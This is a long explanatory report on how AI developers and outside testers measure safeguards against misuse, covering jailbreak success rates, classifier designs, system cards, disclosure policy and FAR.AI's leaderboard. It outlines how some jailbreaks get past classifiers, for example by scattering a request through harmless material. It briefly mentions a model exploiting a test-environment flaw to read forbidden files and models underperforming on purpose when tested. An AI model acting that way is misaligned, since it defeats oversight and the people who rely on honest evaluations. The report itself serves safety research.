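The FlagEval team at BAAI, a research institute in Beijing, tested several such models for its *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025). It wrote 120 plain harmful requests, 20 in each of six categories modelled on HarmBench, and 96 jailbreak prompts. A refusal scored zero, and other responses scored higher the more specific and convincing they were. A higher figure in any column therefore means more harmful help, for both plain requests and jailbreaks.

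| Model | Plain requests, reasoning off | Plain requests, reasoning on | Jailbreaks, reasoning off | Jailbreaks, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.3% | 32.5% | 75.0% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.5% | 30.0% | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash more likely to give harmful answers to plain requests but less likely to give them to jailbreaks. Its harmful answers rose from 22 to 39 on plain requests and fell from 72 to 32 on jailbreaks (counts calculated from percentages). Of the 17 extra harmful answers to plain requests, ten were about chemical and biological weapons or drugs and five were about cybercrime. Compared with V3, R1 also did worst in the category covering chemical and biological weapons and drugs.

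With so few prompts, the 14-point increase on plain requests has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the true effect could be quite small. The 42-point improvement on jailbreaks is far too large to be due to chance.

Whether reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash safer overall therefore depends on how people ask. If *j* is the share of harmful requests that use a jailbreak, the two effects cancel out when

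14.2 × (1 − *j*) = 41.7 × *j*

which gives a *j* of about 0.25. With FlagEval's prompts, reasoning prevents more harmful answers than it adds if more than a quarter of harmful requests use a jailbreak. Otherwise it does more harm than good. Jailbreaks made up 44% of the FlagEval prompts, so a single combined score would favour reasoning. But people who ask a chatbot for criminal help on impulse probably don't bother with a jailbreak, and for them the plain requests are the better guide.

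With reasoning on, the model gave harmful help about equally often whether or not the prompt contained a jailbreak. Reasoning may have helped it recognize the request behind the jailbreak, which it then treated as leniently as a plain one. This is only a guess, because the prompts with and without jailbreaks contained different requests. But it fits FlagEval's analysis of the plain requests, in which the model showed awareness that the topic was controversial in 96% of its reasoning summaries, yet still gave harmful detail in 35% of its answers.

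Reasoning made Qwen3-235B worse at resisting plain requests and no better at resisting jailbreaks, while DeepSeek-V3.1 improved slightly on both. The report describes Claude Sonnet 4 as the only model that reasoning clearly made safer, but the difference was two requests out of 120. Claude resisted every jailbreak with and without reasoning, so reasoning could not improve its jailbreak results.

*Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) made the same comparison for a smaller Qwen model, Qwen3-32B. Attacks succeeded 53.8% of the time with reasoning off and 56.1% with it on, a difference so small that it could easily be due to chance.

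Comparing one model with reasoning on and off doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of reasoning, because a developer can train the two modes separately. If Google trained Gemini on more safety examples with direct answers than with reasoned ones, the gap on plain requests would reflect that choice. Google's next model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 6.7% on plain requests and 3.1% on jailbreaks in a single trial, which suggests that the problem wasn't permanent.

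FlagEval also tested GPT-5 at four levels of reasoning effort. Its scores on plain requests stayed between 3.3% and 5.8%, with no steady trend, and only one of the 96 jailbreaks succeeded at any level. In an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting the product offers, because most usage looks like that, and tests capabilities at the highest. The choice of setting would make little difference to the safety scores of a model like GPT-5, but testing a model like Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning would make it look safer on plain requests than it was for users who turned reasoning on.

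### Pairs of related models

Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, ran 35 automated attacks on three pairs of closely related models, each with one model that reasons and one that doesn't. The attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time against the reasoning models and 45.5% against the others, and the researchers conclude that reasoning models are slightly more robust on average.

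This conclusion depends on how the results are averaged. The 35 attacks fall into seven categories, but 17 belong to one, a well-known family of role-play jailbreaks, and two categories contain only one attack each. If each category counts equally, the order reverses, with 45.1% for the reasoning models and 44.4% for the others.

The results for single categories are more informative. Requests for malicious software succeeded 65.5% of the time against the reasoning models and 84.4% against the others, and the reasoning model was more resistant in all three pairs. But an automated attack that refines its prompts over many attempts succeeded 81.5% of the time against R1, compared with 3.7% against V3. In the Llama pair, the same attack succeeded less often against the reasoning model than against its counterpart. Judging by the percentages, there were probably about 27 responses per model for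 this attack, which is enough to be confident about a gap as large as the one between R1 and V3, but not about small gaps.

The pairs also differ in ways other than reasoning. The Qwen pair compares a general reasoning model with one specialised in programming. In the Llama pair, Nvidia made the reasoning model and reduced it from 70 billion parameters to 49 billion. Nvidia's safety training could explain that model's better results as easily as the reasoning could.

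Chen and colleagues compared reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts in 12 pairs, including Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off. The reasoning model was less safe in nine pairs, safer in two and equally safe in one, with an average difference of about five points. They conclude that reasoning models are generally more fragile. But in nine of the pairs, the counterpart was a base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Such a model might avoid giving harmful help because it can't answer the question properly, so a low rate of harmful answers is weak evidence that it refuses harmful requests.

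Some of the attacks also target the reasoning process, so they have more to exploit in a reasoning model. In the three pairs where the non-reasoning model had been instruction-trained, the reasoning model did worse by 2, 5 and 11 points. These results are consistent with reasoning making models less safe, but three pairs are too few to show that this holds for reasoning models in general.

### Comparing models from different companies

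A reasoning model from one company and an ordinary model from another can differ in their training data, refusal training, size, system prompt and filters, and any of these may matter more than reasoning. In the FlagEval tests, models with reasoning on scored from 1.7% to 50% on plain harmful requests, while switching reasoning on or off changed a single model's score by at most 17.5 points.

Comparing models from different companies can therefore support either conclusion, depending on which pair is chosen. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning effort scored 4.2% and DeepSeek's non-reasoning V3 scored 30.8%, which would suggest that reasoning makes models much safer. But xAI's reasoning model Grok-3-mini scored 50% and Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning scored 7.5%, which would suggest the opposite. Testing more companies would not solve this if those that release reasoning models also tend to spend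 either more or less on safety than other companies.

Results also depend on the test. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no harmful help in response to FlagEval's 96 jailbreaks, but the attacks used by Chen's team succeeded against it 30% of the time. Someone who compared one company's score from FlagEval with another's from Chen's paper could mistake a difference between the tests for an effect of reasoning.

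## How developers and government institutes test safeguards before release

Before releasing a model, a developer tests what the model can do and how well its safeguards prevent misuse. For a capability test, the testers remove the safeguards, often by using a "helpful-only" version of the model that was not trained to refuse. The score shows how much damage a jailbreak could do. For a safeguard test, they leave some or all of the safeguards on and measure how often they can get harmful help, or how much work it takes.

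Tests with and without safeguards can give opposite impressions of the same model. Anthropic reports in its September 2026 system card that, with safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit for part of the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic publishes no such score for Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model, because its classifiers were triggered throughout the capability tests and passed the work to the older Opus 4.8. Someone who saw only Fable 5.1's results might conclude that the underlying model was mediocre at hacking.

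A working group at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, is trying to make biological evaluations comparable between organisations. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) separates four kinds of test, each of which supports a different conclusion: tests of an underlying model, a configured system, a set of safeguards, and how access to AI changes what people can do.

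The right test also depends on the type of safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sorts safeguards by function. One category is capability limitation, which means training a model so that it never acquires the dangerous knowledge. An ordinary capability test can check this, since the model should fail it. Testing refusal training requires harmful prompts, both plain and disguised. Testing classifiers requires harmful examples and a large sample of ordinary traffic, to show how many honest users they block. Account review is the hardest to test, because the testers would have to behave like criminals for weeks on accounts that the reviewers didn't recognise.

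### Training a model to give limited answers

OpenAI changed the aim of its refusal training when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Its earlier reasoning models learned to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either help fully or decline. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how badly this approach can fail on a dual-use question. They worded a request for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge in two ways. o3 answered the neutral version in full and refused the more suspicious-sounding one, although the answers would have been equally useful to a bomber.

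Safe-completion training judges the answer instead of the apparent intent. It keeps the first stage of deliberative alignment, in which the model learns to reason about written rules, but gives the model three options: a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, or a refusal that suggests something else. In the reinforcement learning stage, two scoring models rate each answer from 0 to 1, and the training multiplies their scores:

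reward = helpfulness × safety

In an invented example, a complete set of instructions for a weapon might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A curt refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation with safety advice might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. This scoring favors the most useful answer that stays within the rules. Helpfulness includes indirect help, so a well-explained refusal with good alternatives can also earn a high reward.

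OpenAI rewrote its policy on crime to focus on whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier, instead of whether the user was asking for advice on wrongdoing. A model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, for instance, but it should refuse even general information to someone who has announced a plan to hurt people.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe completions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. They also compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training, which gives a better idea of how much the method itself contributed. The model trained with safe completions was safer than the other on dual-use prompts but about equally safe on malicious ones, and slightly less safe on malicious requests about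 crime. Much of GPT-5's advantage on malicious prompts may therefore have come from other improvements.

GPT-5's remaining failures were also milder than o3's. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In a separate test on crime, human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's.

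The experimental model's safe answers to malicious prompts gained more than a point for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. But the scale gives a flat refusal a 1 and safety education a 2, so a model trained to say something useful when it declines will gain almost by definition. The prompts also came from ordinary use, and the study didn't measure resistance to someone who keeps attacking. Such a person can build on a limited answer by asking for one more detail at a time.

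Safe completions also make refusal rates harder to interpret, because they produce more answers that neither refuse nor help with a crime.

### How Anthropic trains its classifiers

Developers have to balance refusal training against everything else they want the model to do. A classifier performs only one task, and developers can retrain it without changing the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds classifiers from a written "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, permitted content includes explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content includes how to acquire restricted chemicals.

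1. A helpful-only model writes questions that cover every category on both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, rewording them and applying known jailbreak styles. A model also invents new attacks.
3. The team adds harmless questions and answers from contractors, so that the classifiers learn what ordinary use looks like.
4. The team trains one classifier to read the user's input and another to read the output. The output classifier estimates, after each token, whether the whole answer will turn out to be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

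When a new threat appears, Anthropic can edit the constitution and generate new training data. The constitution's list of permitted content matters as much as its list of forbidden content, because without the permitted list the classifiers would tend to block anything that mentions chemistry.

In a test reported in a 2025 paper, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. Nobody got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be practical.

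A later, more permissive version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of failed attacks were against the earlier version, so they are not evidence that the later one resists jailbreaks.

The attackers found a programming error that let the service send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the error, because the classifier itself worked.

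### Cheaper classifiers in 2026

Further attacks on this design exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless material, or have the model disguise its answer from a classifier that couldn't see the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* addresses both with an "exchange classifier", which reads the output together with the input. This took 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers, so the team added a first stage that needed little compute, and later replaced that stage with a probe on the model's activations.

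*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the four designs. It defines a serious jailbreak as one that drew answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Computing cost, old design = 100 | Serious jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
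| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the lower cost. The newest design would add less than 1% to the cost of running a model, assuming the old one still added about 24%. In the final system, the probe passed only about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier.

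The evidence that the newest design is also the most secure is thinner. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious jailbreaks. If attempts were independent, there would still be a 12% chance of finding one or none:

e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12

The final system is probably harder to break than the old one, but a single jailbreak isn't enough to measure by how much or to tell the last three designs apart.

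A note about the two-stage system reports that nobody in Anthropic's bounty programme found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in detail, but that experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. This is another reason for caution, because whether attackers fail depends on their skill and time as well as on the system.

The improvement in false positives is also smaller than the drop Anthropic reports, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%, because its rebuilt version of the old design already refused only 0.073%. The 0.05% is also an average over all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons or biology. The team found that a probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifiers did, so scientists presumably have more than one in 2,000 harmless requests blocked.

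Broader and more cautious classifiers inconvenience users much more. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A session can contain many requests, so that figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of queries. But it shows that a product may not match the low false-positive rate reported in a paper if its developer wants a wide safety margin.

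A jailbreak does less damage if it makes the model less capable. One attack on Claude Opus 4 cut its score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49%, and another cut it to 32.3%. The range of these drops matters more than the average because an attacker will choose the jailbreak that reduces the model's capability the least.

### The system cards of autumn 2026

The main safeguard results for Anthropic's and OpenAI's September models look alike at first, since nearly all are percentages in the eighties or nineties.

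| Test | Prompts | Safeguards tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 16 policy areas | Mostly direct requests | Refusal training | 94.67% harmless |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Harmful examples from every blocked category | Classifiers | All or nearly all flagged |
| OpenAI, biology | Attack prompts | Refusal training | 97.3% refused |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Jailbreak prompts | Refusal training | 91.5% refused |
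| SecureBio for OpenAI, biology | Requests the model should refuse | Model with its safeguards | 82.9% refused |

The tests in the table measure different things, which explains how GPT-6 Astra could score lowest on the one with the most protection. SecureBio wrote its own questions and decided which ones should be refused, whereas OpenAI chose the attack prompts for its biology test. For cyberattacks, Anthropic's classifier result measures a filter, while OpenAI's 91.5% measures the model itself.

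Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos 5.1 gave bad answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and that it accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Opus 5. The extra classifiers on Fable 5.1 may more than make up for this in biology and hacking, but not in fraud or burglary.

The classifier tests may leave out some kinds of harmful request. To measure how well Fable 5.1 blocks harmful searches for software flaws, Anthropic took examples from traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged and had a language model grade them, so the test excluded anything those probes had missed. The first stage of Fable 5.1's safeguard is also a probe, and if it misses the same kinds of request, the test would make coverage look better than it is. Attacks by people are a useful check because they don't depend on what a monitor has already flagged.

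Anthropic reports finding no "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This does not rule out less severe ones, and it depends on a severity scale that Anthropic developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Anthropic also says that jailbreaking the model's cyber safeguards is extremely difficult but possible.

Safeguards can worsen a model's results for honest users. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that in Anthropic's table of capability results, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on a set of command-line tasks. The tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity, and the safeguards caused the difference. Paddo also notes that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model, so a company that passes blocked requests to an older model has to test that model's safeguards too.

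OpenAI's card focuses more on attacks. The company attributes Astra's improvement to new training methods and to internal and external jailbreak testing, in which it fixed weaknesses as testers found them. These fixes make the product safer, but they also make its scores on similar attacks less informative. OpenAI also trained Astra to be stricter with users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. A tester with an unflagged account would see little of this added strictness, and a criminal who opened a new account might also avoid it.

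Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) treats safeguards and misuse in separate chapters. The safeguards chapter covers training, filters at the time of use, account enforcement and a trusted access scheme called the Fairwind Program. The misuse chapter is mostly about the model's capabilities. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it covers threat modelling, then whether the model has reached Google's critical capability levels, the points at which Google's framework calls for stronger protection. It also has sections on outside testing and on whether the model noticed that it was being tested and underperformed on purpose.

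A model that recognises it is being tested could distort the results of safeguard tests as well as capability tests. It might refuse more often than it would with a real user, and the measured refusal rate would then be too high.

Thresholds like Google's decide how much protection a model gets. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November and judged that they did not reach its higher biological threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but complains that outsiders can't tell what score would have changed it. If no score is fixed in advance, a company can find each new model only slightly more dangerous than the last and never reach the point where it must act.

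### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK government set up its institute, now part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in November 2023. The institute tests both capabilities and safeguards, often before a model's release. Its best-known safeguard measure is the time its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. This is easier to interpret than a refusal rate because it shows roughly how much effort it takes to break the system and doesn't depend on a fixed list of prompts that a developer could train against.

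In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, the institute compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one. Even so, the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

Both findings can be true, and which one matters more depends on the attacker. A jailbreak that requires seven hours of expert work would stop nearly everyone who tries one out of curiosity or anger, but an organised group with comparable skills could do it in less than a day. The comparison also covers only one field, in which developers had invested heavily, so it provides little evidence of how long it would take to get help with fraud.

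The time needed to find a jailbreak is also hard to compare between testers. A specialist with automated tools and a library of earlier attacks might need far less time than a newcomer. The one serious jailbreak of Anthropic's newest classifiers took 30 hours to find, but the attackers, members of a bounty programme, reported their own hours, and the attack didn't get the model to answer all eight questions.

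The institute has continued to test leading models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, but it depends on companies for early access. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it for testing. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the company had left the institute out of testing before a release.

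Anthropic did not directly explain why it had not submitted Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute. Its announcement, quoted in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), said that the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that the company was working with the US government to expand access to domestic and international partners. Over the summer, the US had imposed an export ban on the previous generation of the model because of concerns that people could bypass its safeguards. Anthropic may therefore have had little freedom to send Mythos 5.1 abroad, but it hasn't given that as its reason.

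The institute could presumably still attack Fable 5.1's safeguards as any customer could, but that would not show what the model can do without them. Testing only after release would also leave Anthropic no chance to fix a serious flaw beforehand.

Britain's Cabinet Office responded mildly, telling Jones that the institute continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic. Two months later, Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 had a section on testing by the institute, as the headings of Mowshowitz's commentary show. That section is in the chapter on alignment, which covers whether the model itself behaves badly, rather than the one on safeguards against misuse.

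The episode shows that when testing is voluntary, a government institute with skilled staff and good methods can still lose access to a model because of another government's trade policy or a company's decision.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published the results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards for the other, so the tests mostly concerned the models themselves.

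OpenAI found that the Claude models resisted jailbreaks somewhat less well than o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't reason before answering, were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with harmful projects. The findings have some credibility because neither company simply declared its own products the best.

The exercise had limits as a comparison. Each company used tests it had developed while working on its own models, and it knew far better how to get good behaviour from those models. Most of the tests were for misbehaviour by the models, such as deception or sabotage, and only some covered misuse. OpenAI had also released GPT-5 before the results came out. Still, the exercise tested both companies' models on the same questions with the same judge, which comparing their separate system cards cannot do.

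### A proposed common standard

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, wants to make such comparisons routine for biological misuse. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, one of its technical reports, makes seven recommendations:

1. Developers should report how their safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, with separate results for each kind of biological risk and the false-positive rate on harmless prompts.
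2. They should report robustness in a standard way, including how easily someone can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs afterwards.
3. They should assess each major version of a service separately, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms or for different customers.
4. They should specify how the safeguards will become stricter as a model gives more biological uplift, even within one capability tier.
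5. They should report how they reassess and update their safeguards after new findings.
6. They should introduce trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more capable in science.
7. Where they relax a model's restrictions for those researchers, they should add other forms of oversight.

The first three recommendations would have the most immediate effect on system cards. Anthropic already partly meets the third by stating which version of its model each test used. But its headline result for its cyber classifiers pools all categories of harm, which can hide a complete failure in one small category. The first recommendation, which covers biology, is to report each category separately.

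With shared benchmarks, developers would inevitably train on similar questions, and a public set of dangerous biology questions is itself a hazard. Combining a private shared set with new attacks by outsiders would probably work better than either alone. FAR.AI has a related proposal called a Minimal Standard.

GovAI acknowledges that its recommendations are incomplete. Current evaluations focus on model-level safeguards and leave out much of what surrounds the model, including access controls and monitoring after release. GovAI outlines a way to combine results from all these layers into "safeguard levels" that would indicate the kind of attacker a service can withstand. These levels would be more useful to a regulator than a refusal rate, but someone would have to decide how much good account monitoring can make up for a weak classifier, and there is very little public evidence on that.

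### Bug bounties and secrecy

After release, anyone can look for jailbreaks, but people who find one often have nowhere to report it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) compared the companies' rules in August. Both authors have a stake in the matter because Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers.

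| Developer | Where outsiders can report a jailbreak | May they publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons | Bounty programme, by acceptance only | Only with the company's consent |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 cybersecurity | Unpaid programme open to anyone | Yes, once they have agreed the timing |
| OpenAI, weapons | Bounty programme, by acceptance only | No, a confidentiality agreement covers all findings |
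| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal form in the product | No disclosure process |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | An email address | No disclosure process |

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included partly redacted evidence that xAI's model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

When one jailbreak works on several companies' models, it isn't clear whether the weapons programmes' confidentiality rules allow a researcher who has told one company to warn the others. The company also decides how serious a finding is, usually by criteria that it doesn't publish, and it has an interest in a low rating because it would like to advertise that its safeguards held. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies stay silent partly because they fear lawsuits, since an acknowledged report could later help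 to prove negligence, but they have no direct evidence of this.

Developers have reasons to limit what they publish. If someone publishes a working jailbreak before the company has fixed it, criminals can use it the same day. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, and would let companies keep prompts and harmful outputs confidential. Sharma's team left some details of its classifiers out of its paper to keep the system secure. Publishing detailed test results can also be risky, because a detailed list of what a model got right about a pathogen is partly a guide to the pathogen. But in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI doubts that this fully explains how little companies reveal about their methods.

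Giving outsiders early access also carries risks. During external testing, Mythos 5.1 used a flaw in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. For Astra, OpenAI planned to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations, and to recommend security controls for the riskier tests. These precautions make sense for a model that can break into computer systems, but they also mean that OpenAI chooses who tests it.

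Google argues instead that disclosure programmes don't suit jailbreaks, because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Slow fixes would justify a longer period of secrecy, but they wouldn't justify making researchers report a chemical weapons jailbreak by clicking a thumbs-down button.

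Most of the developers' reasons justify delaying publication and removing dangerous detail, but not permanently withholding the fact that a jailbreak existed, how long it took to find and how quickly the company fixed it. Anthropic's own rules weaken the case for silence, because they let researchers publish cybersecurity jailbreaks but forbid them to publish weapons jailbreaks even after a fix. The greater danger of weapons information could justify withholding more of the content. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference mainly to outside pressure, because Anthropic opened the cybersecurity programme after the US government intervened over Fable 5.

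They propose narrower confidentiality agreements, published grading criteria, programmes that run all year and regular sharing of jailbreaks between companies. Later, an independent clearing house would receive reports, grade them, warn every affected company at once and allow publication after a fixed period. The CERT Coordination Center has played a similar role in computer security since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into the centre's existing process, though companies remain free to ignore them.

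## What it cost to break four leading models

Developers test their own safeguards with different prompts and standards of success, so their results can't be used to rank models from different companies. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same 1,500 attacks on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). It found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini and none for the other two. It also put a price on each result, but the prices need more careful interpretation than the jailbreak counts.

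### How the test worked

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half are technical questions that state no purpose but whose answers would have little legitimate use. The other half make the harmful purpose obvious. Outside specialists reviewed the technical questions and agreed least about chemistry and explosives, where the same knowledge often has industrial uses.

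The team built its attacks from a pool of 67 known techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. These combine into more than 100 million possible attacks, so the team took samples. Software drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500 by hand. The team left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to a refusal and can work better against the strongest models, because they cost too much to run at this scale.

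Running 1,500 attacks on 360 requests would take 540,000 attempts per model, so the team tested in three stages:

1. Each attack faced eight requests per domain and went on in any domain where at least four worked.
2. It then faced 24 new requests from that domain and again had to succeed on half.
3. The survivors faced all 72 requests. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of them, or 54, counted as a universal jailbreak.

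The first stage probably rejected few good attacks. An attack that worked on exactly 75% of requests would fail that stage only about 3% of the time. An attack needed to pass in just one of the five domains to count toward a model's total.

GPT-5.4-mini judged the responses, counting one as harmful only if it complied with the request, stayed on topic and contained enough of the details on a checklist written for that request. In a comparison with human labels for 600 responses, the judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. The published counts of jailbreaks are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

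### The counts

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 hand-picked attacks | Average cost, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 (estimate) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 (estimate) |

Expert guidance made more difference than the raw counts show, because the expert had half as many attacks. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 77% for Grok and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini. The hand-picked attacks were also more likely to work in three or more domains. They mostly exploited the same weak points as the random attacks, since both did best in the same domains. One person chose all 500 without tailoring them to any model, so another expert could have produced quite different numbers.

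The hand-picked attacks also make the zero success rates for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol more convincing. Choosing techniques by experience multiplied the success rate on the weaker models by at least twelve, but still never succeeded against these two. Their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had no universal jailbreaks either.

Timm and colleagues screened Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning setting but Grok and Gemini at a high one. They expect more reasoning to make a model harder to jailbreak. If so, the difference put Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that resisted, at a disadvantage.

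Without a jailbreak, the models mostly refused. The team sent each of the 360 plain requests ten times, and Grok 4.5 gave harmful help at least once for 15 of them. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol did so for one each and Fable 5 for none. All 17 were technical questions. But jailbreaks worked almost as well on openly malicious requests as on technical ones, according to the summary of an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, in Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. Gleave's charitable explanation is that developers don't train models to refuse based on stated intent because an attacker will leave it out.

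### Why biology was different

Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. Searching with expert guidance had found ten for the older Grok 4.3, but none for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, is therefore wrong to say that $58 was enough for an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain.

Part of the explanation is visible in how often each service rejected a plain request before the model wrote anything:

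| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 82% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| Chemical | 39% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| Cyber | 0% | 0% | 88% | 100% |

Google and SpaceXAI evidently had filters that worked in biology but had not extended them to most other domains. Part of Gleave's explanation is that developers' voluntary commitments concentrated on biology, and that a safeguard takes about a year of work to get ready for customers. Biology also has a clearer line between dangerous and ordinary questions than, for instance, chemistry. International treaties name the chemical weapons agents, and the sensitive part is manufacturing, which overlaps with ordinary industry.

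The table also shows that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached the same score in different ways. Anthropic's service blocked every plain request before it reached the model. OpenAI's service let most requests about chemistry and explosives through, so stopping them depended on the model's own refusals or on checks of its output.

The judge missed 20 of the 60 harmful biology answers in the human check. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The judge must have missed fewer harmful answers on some attacks, because the ten against Grok 4.3 passed. Still, finding no universal jailbreak in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in cybersecurity, where the judge missed 11% of harmful answers.

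### From counts to prices

The average cost is a simple division:

average cost = API charges for testing the model ÷ universal jailbreaks found

Multiplying the number of jailbreaks by the cost per jailbreak puts the total cost of the random search at about 63 × $58 ≈ $3,650 for Grok and 18 × $278 ≈ $5,000 for Gemini. Each Gemini jailbreak cost 4.8 times as much as a Grok jailbreak because the search found 3.5 times as many jailbreaks for Grok and the total bill for Gemini was 1.4 times as large. The bill depends partly on API prices and answer length, so a company could make its model look harder to break by charging more.

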